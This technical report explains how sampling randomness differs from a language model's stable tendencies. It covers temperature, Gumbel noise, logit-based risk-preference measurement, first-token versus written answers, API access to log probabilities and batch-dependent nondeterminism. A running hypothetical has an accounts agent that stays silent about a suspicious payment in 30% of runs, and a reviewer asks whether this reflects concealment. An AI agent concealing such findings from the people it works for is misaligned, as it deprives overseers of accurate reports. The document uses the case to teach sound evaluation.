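# Separating sampling randomness from stable tendencies in language model outputs

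## Which part of a language model's output is random?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing, which produces a fixed set of numbers, the weights, that determine how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do software agents, which are programs that send emails or edit files by writing out commands. These systems often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Some of that variation comes from a random draw that the software makes on purpose. Other differences between answers, including many that appear when the question changes, come from the model itself. Anyone who wants to know what a model tends to do, or whether its behaviour points to a goal, has to tell the two apart. The deliberate randomness enters at one identifiable step in the procedure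 that produces the text.

### From prompt to token

A language model responds to a prompt, the text supplied by a user or another program, by producing an answer one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) splits each step into two operations. First, a neural network takes the prompt and the answer so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then a separate routine, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and repeats both operations until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

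The network's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one per token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who treat a model's one-token answers as economic choices, write it as follows, with uᵢ(x) for the logit of token i after prompt x, and T for the temperature:

P(i | x, T) = exp(uᵢ(x) / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ(x) / T)

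The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The operator sets the temperature. As it falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token, and as it rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

Suppose an agent reviewing a company's accounts finds a suspicious payment and can either "report" or "stay silent". Suppose also that each option is a single token, that every other token has a negligible probability, and that the logit for "report" is 0.85 higher than the logit for "stay silent". The formula for the probability of "report" then simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85/T)). With the same weights and logits, this probability is about 0.60 at temperature 2 and about 0.70 at temperature 1, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to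 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the logit gap, and raises the probability to about 0.85. At temperature 0.1 it is 0.9998, and it tends to 1 as the temperature nears zero.

Operators often trim the list of candidates as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. For example, an agent that would stay silent in three runs out of ten at temperature 1 reports every time when p is 0.6, because "report" passes the threshold alone and "stay silent" drops off the list.

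The probability of a whole string is the product of the softmax probabilities at each step, including the step that ends the string (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*). Each factor depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. The weights therefore fix a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for any prompt, and this report calls that rule the "policy" from here on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes language models as conditional distributions over outputs, not as functions with one answer per input. That paper advocates against forcing models to give identical outputs every time, but its description holds whether or not one accepts its position. Temperature and trimming alter the final probabilities, so a figure such as "70% report" means little without those settings.

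### The same draw, written as added noise

Sampling a token can be written as adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total, which shows where the randomness enters. Each added number is g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each token. The values of g follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape with a long tail to the right. With this method, each token is picked with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem that goes back to Gumbel's work of 1954.

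The sampler multiplies each token's noise gᵢ by the temperature T, adds the token's logit uᵢ, and picks the token with the largest total, uᵢ + T × gᵢ. Dividing the logits by T instead of multiplying the noise would pick the same token, because rescaling all the totals by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern inference engines (the software that runs models for users), including the widely used vLLM, sample this way because it suits graphics processors.

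In the example, suppose the logit is 0 for "stay silent" and 0.85 for "report". If the random numbers are 0.30 for "report" and 0.75 for "stay silent", the noise values are −0.19 and 1.25. At temperature 1, the totals are 0.66 for reporting and 1.25 for silence, so the agent stays silent. At temperature 0.5, the same noise is halved, so the totals are 0.76 and 0.62 and the agent reports. The agent stays silent only when the noise on "stay silent" exceeds the noise on "report" by more than 0.85/T. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, so at temperature 1 the probability of silence is 1 / (1 + exp(0.85)), or 0.30, which again matches the softmax result.

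The software can sample from the policy without ever computing the 0.70. The method of Ruiz and colleagues works through the vocabulary in blocks, adding noise to the logits and keeping only the highest total from each block. It computes no probabilities, yet its samples follow the softmax distribution exactly. The policy describes how often each output would occur, whether or not the software calculates those probabilities.

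With the settings held fixed, an output is a function of the weights, the prompt and the noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes generation with a causal model in which the choice of language model, the prompt and a list of noise values together determine the exact output. In this causal model, the noise is statistically independent of the weights and the prompt, so the noise values can stay the same when either changes, and they carry no information about the language model. In real systems, a generator computes the noise from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed produces the same noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by having a second party recompute tokens with the same seed. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and small numerical differences between runs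 (serving noise) account for the rest.

This independence holds only until the output is known. If the agent stayed silent at temperature 1, its noise must have favoured silence by more than 0.85, so the output reveals something about the noise. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses this to revise student essays. It infers noise values that would have led a model to write a given essay, then reuses them with a prompt that asks for a better essay, so that the revision stays close to the original. Because students wrote the original essays, the method recovers only noise that is compatible with the text, which is weaker evidence than noise recorded during an actual run.

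### The draw, the distribution and the prompt

In a thought experiment from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an evaluator compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. On some prompts one copy will answer correctly and the other will not, so a single draw from each can suggest a difference that does not exist. With the accounts agent, two copies at temperature 1 would disagree in 42% of paired runs (2 × 0.70 × 0.30). If both copies receive the same noise, they never disagree. Using the same noise for models that do differ therefore supports attributing a difference in their scores to the models and not to luck.

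A single answer is one of the outcomes the policy allows, and random sampling determines which one. If the prompt and settings were the same on both days, nothing else in the model explains why the agent reported on Monday and kept silent on Tuesday.

The weights, the prompt and the temperature determine the distribution at that prompt, so the 0.70 stays the same whatever the individual draws turn out to be. It is as much a fact about the model as an answer it gave every time would be. People tend to call this rate random, but only the individual answers are. About 300 of the next thousand runs will end in silence, though nobody can predict which ones.

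Saying that the model "really" favours reporting and that noise sometimes gets in the way leaves out how strongly the model favours it. Near temperature zero, the agent always reports, and so would a second model in which the logit for "report" leads by 8.5 instead of 0.85. At temperature 1, the second model stays silent in about two of every ten thousand runs, while the first stays silent in three of every ten. The noise has the same distribution in both cases, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the logits. That difference is large enough to matter when deciding whether to leave the agent alone with the accounts.

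The policy also covers how the distribution changes with the prompt. Suppose that adding a sentence saying the finance director approved the payment moves the gap from 0.85 to −0.40. The chance of a report falls to 0.40. This change occurs before any sampling, because the network computes different logits from the different text. Buchanan and Foster observe such shifts directly in models whose logits they can read. Moving an option to another place in a menu of investments can change the value that the model attaches to it. This shift is part of the rule that the weights define, so running the same prompt again will not average it away. It may still look like noise to someone who did not expect position to matter, and separating it from sampling in practice requires some experimental design.

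### Why human choice is harder

The formula for noisy choice predates language models and comes from the study of people. Psychologists and economists had long noticed that a person facing the same options does not always pick the same one. They modelled this by assigning each option a value plus a random term and assuming that the person picks the option with the highest total. They never settled what the random term represents. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper to that year's economics prize, contrasts two interpretations. In the psychological tradition of Thurstone and Luce, choice is itself probabilistic. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the random term to represent what the analyst does not know about the person and the options.

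On either reading nobody observes the noise term, so the analyst has to assume a shape for it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that it is impossible to infer preferences from choices without assumptions about the noise. A wrong assumption can reverse the inferred preference, not just make it less precise. Suppose a person values option B 1 unit more than option A on average. The noise adds 1.5 to A's relative value seven times in ten and subtracts 3.5 the other three times, so it averages zero. This person picks A 70% of the time, and an analyst who assumes symmetrical noise will wrongly conclude that they value A more. Choice data alone cannot expose the error because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain in the working-paper version, the structure of the noise cannot be tested independently of the structure of the preferences. Their solution is to also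 use data on how long people take to choose.

With a language model this difficulty goes away, because engineers wrote the noise term into the sampler and a line of code specifies its distribution. Buchanan and Foster stress that an econometrician has to estimate the index for people, whereas for a model with public weights one can read it off as a list of numbers before any draw. One can also repeat the same choice thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials, which is impossible with a human subject. To replay an answer, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token, change one word (in their example, a favourite colour from blue to purple), and generate the rest with the original noise.

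This advantage has limits. The companies behind the leading proprietary models mostly do not disclose logits, so for those models Buchanan and Foster estimate from repeated choices, much as they would with people. Replaying a run also requires knowing which sampler produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that different sampling mechanisms can produce identical probabilities but imply different outputs for the same run had the model been different. Even with full access, a larger gap remains, because a logit is a score for a token. Treating it as the value of an outcome requires a further assumption, which Buchanan and Foster state explicitly and test.

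### Reading a goal off behaviour

Suppose a reviewer has one transcript, in which the agent found the payment and stayed silent, and suspects a policy of concealment. The 70/30 policy produces such a transcript three times in ten. Even if a concealing agent never reports, one silence is only 1/0.30, or about 3.3, times as likely under concealment as under the 70/30 policy, which is weak evidence of a motive. A fluent explanation in the transcript adds less evidence than it seems to, because the sampler also drew those words, each conditional on the words before it.

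The opposite mistake is to dismiss the silence as "just sampling". If the rate is 0.30, an agent that handles a thousand such payments will stay silent on about 300 of them, and an explanation of the agent's behaviour has to account for that rate. The reviewer should also check whether the sampler worked correctly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in the service that runs Anthropic's models, undetected for weeks, which systematically kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. It would have been wrong to explain those outputs by the model's aims, because a fault in the software around the model caused them.

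## What do token probabilities reveal about a tendency?

When a choice takes a single token, an investigator can read its probability directly instead of estimating it from samples. The accounts agent reports a suspicious payment with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, and one pass through the network gives that figure, apart from any serving noise. An investigator who sampled instead would see about 14 reports in 20 runs, but occasionally as few as 10 or as many as 18 by chance. Even after 1,000 runs, the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and getting within one point at 95% confidence takes about 8,000 runs.

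Reading the probabilities helps most when the behaviour is rare. If the agent stays silent once in 10,000 runs, nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs will contain no silence, and the investigator cannot tell this agent from one that never stays silent. A single reading of the probabilities distinguishes the two. Repeating the reading on the same prompt gives the same figure, so new information has to come from other prompts.

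### Logits as observed preferences

In a July 2026 study, Buchanan and Foster use such readings to measure what models prefer. They treat the logit as the value in the random utility model, the economists' formula for noisy choice. When a model's weights are public, they record the logit before sampling a token, so sampling noise does not enter the estimate.

The task is to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies around its average), asks for the preferred one, and ends with "I choose Option", which the model completes with A or B. Returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which makes 170 possible portfolios. All twelve models answer without reasoning first. Seven have public weights and come from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The other five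 are closed: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google.

To turn logits into a risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

A positive β means that the model dislikes risk, and a larger β means that it gives up more return to avoid it. They then assume that the logit gap between A and B is

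u(A) − u(B) = α + κ × (V(A) − V(B))

Here κ converts units of value into logits, and α is any advantage option A gets from its label and place in the list. To remove α, they present each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped, and take half the difference between the two logit gaps. For example, if A leads by 1.2 logits before the swap and trails by 0.4 after it, the portfolios account for 0.8 logits and A's label and place account for 0.4.

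For the open models, this equation was fitted to 680 pairs in both orders, with one pass through the network per prompt. It explained between 89% and 98% of the variance in the gaps. Because no outputs were sampled, the remaining variance comes from the equation departing from the model's actual scores, not from sampling noise.

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. The size of κ varied much more among the open models, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4. β determines which portfolio a model leans towards, and κ strongly affects how reliably the model picks it. One example is a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. At temperature 1 and with position effects removed, the fitted equations predict that Ministral 3, which has the highest β, takes the safer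 portfolio 58% of the time, while Gemma 4 takes the riskier one 99% of the time.

For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster had to rely on sampling. They gave each model 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times per order, for a total of 16,000 queries per model. They then searched for the parameters that made the observed counts most probable. Choices alone reveal κ only in the ratio κ/T, so recovering κ requires knowing the temperature T. The estimate of β is a ratio of two coefficients in which the temperature cancels out, so β is safer to compare across providers.

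As a check, Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen risk attitudes and measured the result on pairs held out from training. For a target β of 0.0001 they recovered 0.000087, and for 0.0045 they recovered 0.00456. They write that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 reported standard errors from the estimates. The differences are small in practical terms. The retraining fitted logit gaps to the formula, so the result shows that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form, but not that models have such preferences without this retraining.

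### Which consistency tests held

A model could produce a value of β without having anything that counts as a preference, so Buchanan and Foster ran six tests drawn from the axioms economists use to define consistent choice. Each test is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means full consistency.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all its probability on the offered labels | 0.758–1.000 | 0.964–1.000 |
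| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 | 0.000–0.072 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c | 0.957–1.000 | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the odds between A and B when a worse option C joins the list | 0.122–0.920 | 0.301–0.802 |

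Monotonicity, continuity and transitivity held or nearly held. They are also the easier tests, because they depend only on which option is more likely, not how much more likely it is. For example, a model passes the monotonicity test if it picks the better portfolio 51% of the time. Buchanan and Foster also scored these three after removing the effect of position.

The models did badly on reflexivity. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the twelve, 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between two descriptions of the same portfolio. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, meaning that one label took more than 99.9% of the probability. The closed models were sampled 20 times per menu, so even an unbiased model would average about 0.82, because 20 draws rarely split exactly ten and ten. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Buchanan and Foster tested this way, scored 0.072 or less, far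 too low for sampling noise to explain.

Buchanan and Foster say in their main text that this failure has no economic consequence, because the two portfolios are the same and the investor ends up with the same one regardless, but their appendix suggests otherwise. They count how often an open model picks the same slot in both orders, so that position rather than content decides the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It happened in 14% of comparisons where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally attractive. An investor who delegates a hard choice will therefore sometimes get a different portfolio because of the order of the list.

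Models can fail the last test even though they use softmax. Within one prompt, softmax makes the odds between A and B depend only on their two logits, but adding option C changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits for A and B. Gemma 4 scored 0.122. For a single comparison, that score would mean that adding a third portfolio worse than both others had changed the odds between them by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.920, the factor would be about 1.2. Models with a strong position bias also tended to do worse on this test, which suggests to Buchanan and Foster that the two failures are related.

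### When a logit gap measures strength of preference

At temperature 1, a gap of 2 logits always means that one token is about 7.4 times as likely as the other. It also means that the model's preference is twice as strong as with a gap of 1, but only if we assume that κ stays the same from one prompt to the next. If κ can vary, a wide gap may reflect a large difference in value or just a prompt on which the model's scores are spread out.

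Buchanan and Foster's data give reasons to doubt the assumption. An algorithm picked their 680 pairs to make the estimates as precise as possible, which favours portfolios that differ a lot. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random instead, κ rose in all seven open models, by between 7% and 47%, while β moved by 12% at most. One explanation is that logits level off as the difference in value grows, so an extra unit of value counts for less between very unequal portfolios. The equation also explained much less of the variance on the random pairs, between 48% and 71%. The failure of the independence test is another reason for doubt, since an irrelevant third option should not change the strength of a preference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ordering of options is fairly stable but the strength of the preferences is not.

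Gemma 4's κ is nearly forty times that of Llama 3.1 8B. An investor can use this difference to judge how much more predictable one model's choices will be than the other's at a given temperature. Comparing how much value the two models place on returns requires a further assumption, because any positive rescaling of a model's values, with κ adjusted to match, leads to the same logits.

Even β, which does not depend on κ, changes with the wording of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the measurement with two other wordings, one a compact list without conversational framing. For Gemma 4, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact list, so a clearly cautious model became almost indifferent to risk. Ministral 3 was the most risk averse of the seven open models under the original wording, but three others were more risk averse than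 it under the compact list. Sampling randomness did not cause any of these shifts, because the figures are calculated directly from the logits.

### The first token and the written answer

The first token's probability describes a tendency only if that token carries the answer, and chat models often begin with something else. Suppose a model's reply to a multiple-choice question starts with "Sure" with probability 0.95, "C" with probability 0.03 and "A" with probability 0.01. An evaluator who compares only the letters will record C, even though only 3% of replies start with it. The 95% that start with "Sure" may well go on to choose A.

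*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a chat model's first-token probabilities disagree with the answer it writes. The study asked six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions from American opinion surveys, ten times each with the options in a different order. For every reply, it compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the full text, which was extracted by a classifier that was right 99% of the time on test data. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and in 13.3% for the one with 70 billion. Refusals caused part of the disagreement, since a model can give one letter the highest probability and then decline to answer, but a considerable share had other causes.

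Asking for a reply that starts with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers for most models, but didn't remove it. Showing an example often made it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was told to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. An evaluator looking only at probabilities would have found a strong preference for C that came mostly from the example.

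*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) tested whether first-token probabilities or written answers are more stable when the question changes slightly. It used four models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The two measures disagreed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B and in 56.8% for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. The researchers then shuffled the options and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied, with zero meaning that the answer never changed. Gemma 7B's entropy was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written answer, while Mistral 7B's was 0.52 by both. Part of Gemma's apparent instability therefore came from the measuring method. Gemma tended to begin by repeating the word "Answer:", but reading the probabilities at a later token, where the letter should appear, helped only a little.

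These models are more than two years old, so we can't assume the percentages hold for current ones. Buchanan and Foster's results bear on the cause of the mismatch in newer models. When the reply already began with "I choose Option", Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 put more than 99.9% of their probability on the two labels, leaving almost none for an opening such as "Sure". The same model might still choose a different portfolio if it wrote the whole reply itself. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the open models reason before answering, β fell by almost half in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The position bias grew in all four, and in one it changed direction. The immediate answer reflects a real tendency of the model, but a user who lets the model reason first will see a different one.

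### Probability outside the expected tokens

Several tokens can express the same answer. Suppose the accounts agent's next word is "ignore" with probability 0.30, "report" with 0.25, "flag" with 0.25 and "escalate" with 0.20. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would choose "ignore" every time. But the other three words all raise the alarm, so the agent does so in 70% of ordinary runs. An investigator who compares only "ignore" and "report" would wrongly conclude that the agent is more likely to ignore the problem than to raise the alarm.

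The remedy is to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, which is tricky even when the answer is a single letter. The Llama vocabulary has separate entries for capital and small letters and for versions with a space in front, so Buchanan and Foster found seven tokens that count as the label A and summed over all of them. Their rule ignores case and spaces, so a reply that began with the article "a" would also have counted as option A. Free text has endless equivalent answers, so it is more practical to sample replies and classify them by meaning.

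A model can also put probability on tokens that match none of the options. Llama 3.1 70B placed about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. Buchanan and Foster note that some models start their replies with a formatting mark, such as an asterisk for bold type, and that these replies may still contain a choice. Rescaling A and B to add up to 100% assumes that the missing quarter would have split in the same proportions. It is safer to report the missing share next to the split, as the completeness score does.

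Trimming the candidate list, as top-p does, has the opposite effect and makes a tendency look absolute. An option that the setting removes will never appear, however many samples are drawn, although an operator using other settings will see it. Buchanan and Foster kept top-p at 1 for this reason. Sampling from a truncated system measures how the deployed product behaves, which may be the goal, but it is a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

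### What the providers let outsiders measure

An investigator with suitable hardware can read every logit and choose any temperature for an open-weights model. For a closed model, both depend on what the API allows.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's two main text interfaces, lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in the answer. Users can also request up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position and set the temperature between 0 and 2. According to the page, support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

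Token probabilities are easier to get from older chat models. Buchanan and Foster write that they sampled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini because the OpenAI API exposes no log probabilities. OpenAI's reference lists an option to return them, which contradicts this as a general claim. In early October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still listed the two versions they tested, with no shutdown date. A trial request would show whether their sampled results can be checked against actual probabilities.

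Access to token probabilities is narrower on the newest models. Developers report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature or return log probabilities only when the user sets the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide to the company's flagship, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* lists it for that model family too. The rule for GPT-5.4 may not apply to the other models that offer "none", so researchers would need to test whether each one returns log probabilities at that setting.

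LiteLLM, which makes software that forwards requests to many providers, tells users in *GPT-6 Astra* to leave the temperature unset because OpenAI rejects Astra requests that include it. *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a Japanese overview from the vendor CometAPI, adds that OpenAI also advises removing the settings for top-p and alternative tokens. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the pattern of the earlier models.

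The evidence for Anthropic and Google comes from Buchanan and Foster, who tested three models around June 2026, all at temperature 1. They report that Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities, so they relied on 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Google's API returned log probabilities for the first token, and most of their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite needed only one query per prompt. Because OpenAI's rules differ so much between models, these findings should be tested on newer Claude or Gemini models before being applied to them.

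An outside investigator can measure closed models almost as well as open ones if their APIs return token probabilities, and otherwise only by counting answers. Where an API returns 20 alternatives, one request is enough to measure a one-token choice between common words. If an option is missing from the list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token shown, and no higher than 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. OpenAI does not specify on its reference page whether the returned figures include the effect of temperature. Sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the figures would show whether they do.

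Another setting on that page, the logit bias, adds a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling, which can make a rare answer appear often enough to measure. At temperature 1, adding 9 multiplies the token's odds by about 8,100. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would then appear in about 45% of draws, and dividing its observed odds by 8,100 recovers the original odds. OpenAI cautions that the exact effect varies by model, so the investigator should first test the method on a token whose probability is known.

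If an API offers none of this, the remaining option is repeated sampling. Buchanan and Foster show how to allocate queries to estimate a parameter such as β. The information in one draw is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A, so a draw from an evenly balanced pair carries about 25 times as much information as one from a pair where the model chooses the same option 99% of the time. They recommend a broad first round to find the pairs near indifference and a second round concentrated on those pairs. Newer OpenAI models do not return several answers to one request, so every draw requires a separate call. With a model such as Astra, each draw includes a new chain of thought, so the resulting rate describes the reasoning and the answer together, at a temperature set by the provider.

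## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the randomness?

At temperature zero, the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This removes sampling noise, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs because the logits vary slightly between runs. Greedy decoding also discards most of the information in the logits about the policy, such as how close the second most likely token was to the first.

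### Why the logits vary

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many models run in a number format called BF16, which has similar precision, at two to three significant decimal digits.

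The order varies because servers process several users' requests together in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced most of the variation to this practice. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. A user's logits can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time.

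The lab points out that running a language model normally involves no operations that depend on the order in which the processor's parallel cores finish. A common explanation had blamed the variation on results being added in that order. The lab also notes that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. A server that received the same set of requests twice would return the same answers. But users can't see or control each other's requests, so the variation looks random to any one of them.

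The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A different order of additions can swap the two, and greedy decoding then picks "butter". Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the recipe may be quite different.

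### How often greedy outputs differ

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weights model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and later near-ties between possible next tokens split the answers further. When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

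The eight runs out of 1,000 show how often the state of the server changed which token ranked first. They do not mean that the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%. A rounding difference could change the outcome only if the two tokens had almost equal logits, so ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would probably have picked them about equally often.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two logits have to be for batching to change the top token. They ran the same texts through a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. As a control, they also ran each text alone a second time, which never changed the top token. Batching changed it in 62 of 32,640 predictions. In all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, a gap that small occurring in only about 4% of all predictions.

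How often the top token changed depended heavily on the number format. On one graphics processor, it changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, and never in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory.

A low rate per token adds up over a long answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a version of the model trained on school maths problems. When it wrote out solutions, about 0.65% of tokens changed with the batch. The solutions averaged 119 tokens, so if the changes were independent, about 54% of solutions would contain at least one changed token, which is close to the measured 53.8%.

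A quick check can easily miss the effect of batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B alone and in several batches. The output from a batch of eight differed from the single-prompt output from token 58 onwards, while the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar pattern with texts of 384 tokens, where a batch of eight changed more than half of the gaps between the top two logits and a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed any. A developer who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the system was fully reproducible.

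### How far the probabilities drift

At ordinary temperatures, serving noise also changes the probabilities that the sampler draws from. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They gave exam questions to four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, mixed each question into batches of 2 to 16, and repeated every configuration 50 times. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. They stopped where the answers diverged, so that they only compared predictions made from the same preceding text.

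About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 points. The large movements were almost all in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but softmax turns the same change in a logit into a larger change in probability when the options are close. With two tokens, widening the gap between their logits by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but one of 0.99 only to 0.991.

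The amount of drift was almost the same on three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei, and it changed little between models of 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Two processors with similar drift could still give different answers.

Fu and colleagues found that drift grew with batch size, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the disturbance was almost the same size for batches of 2 and 64. The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement. It isn't safe to assume that either result holds for another system.

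For the accounts agent, which reports a suspicious payment with probability 0.70, a shift of 0.1 in the logit gap would move that probability to about 0.68 or 0.72. This change is too small to make a cautious agent reckless, but it means that the weights determine the policy only up to rounding error, and that an investigator shouldn't rely much on the third decimal place of a probability read from a busy server.

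Small differences in probability can still disrupt training when they build up. In reinforcement learning, developers often generate answers with one program and update the weights with another, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but ran smoothly with a statistical correction or when the two programs gave identical results.

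### When the setting does nothing

Users of commercial models depend on the provider for all of this. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the temperature setting in its developer software, says that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use software tools, nevertheless calls its Claude runs deterministic because it set the temperature to zero.

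Some models ignore the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and ignores any value a user sends. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports the same problem with OpenAI's reasoning models. The forwarding service accepted a request for temperature zero but let the model run at its default, without warning that the setting was unsupported. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that setting the temperature causes no error and has no effect.

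A researcher can therefore report "temperature 0" in good faith for outputs that came from ordinary sampling. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on judging the quality of software requirements at several temperatures. The model's median accuracy was 0.64 at temperature 0 and 0.66 at temperature 1, and its results varied between runs even at the lowest settings. This could mean that temperature matters little for the task, but the same pattern would appear if the setting never took effect.

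### What it costs to make outputs identical

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem but slow the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The lab had done little to optimise that version, so the gap could shrink.

*MarginGate* (2026) takes less computation because it uses the fast kernels for most tokens and repeats the calculation with deterministic ones only when the top two logits are close. It restored identical outputs on Llama 3.1 8B by rechecking about 19% of steps, and on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by rechecking 15%.

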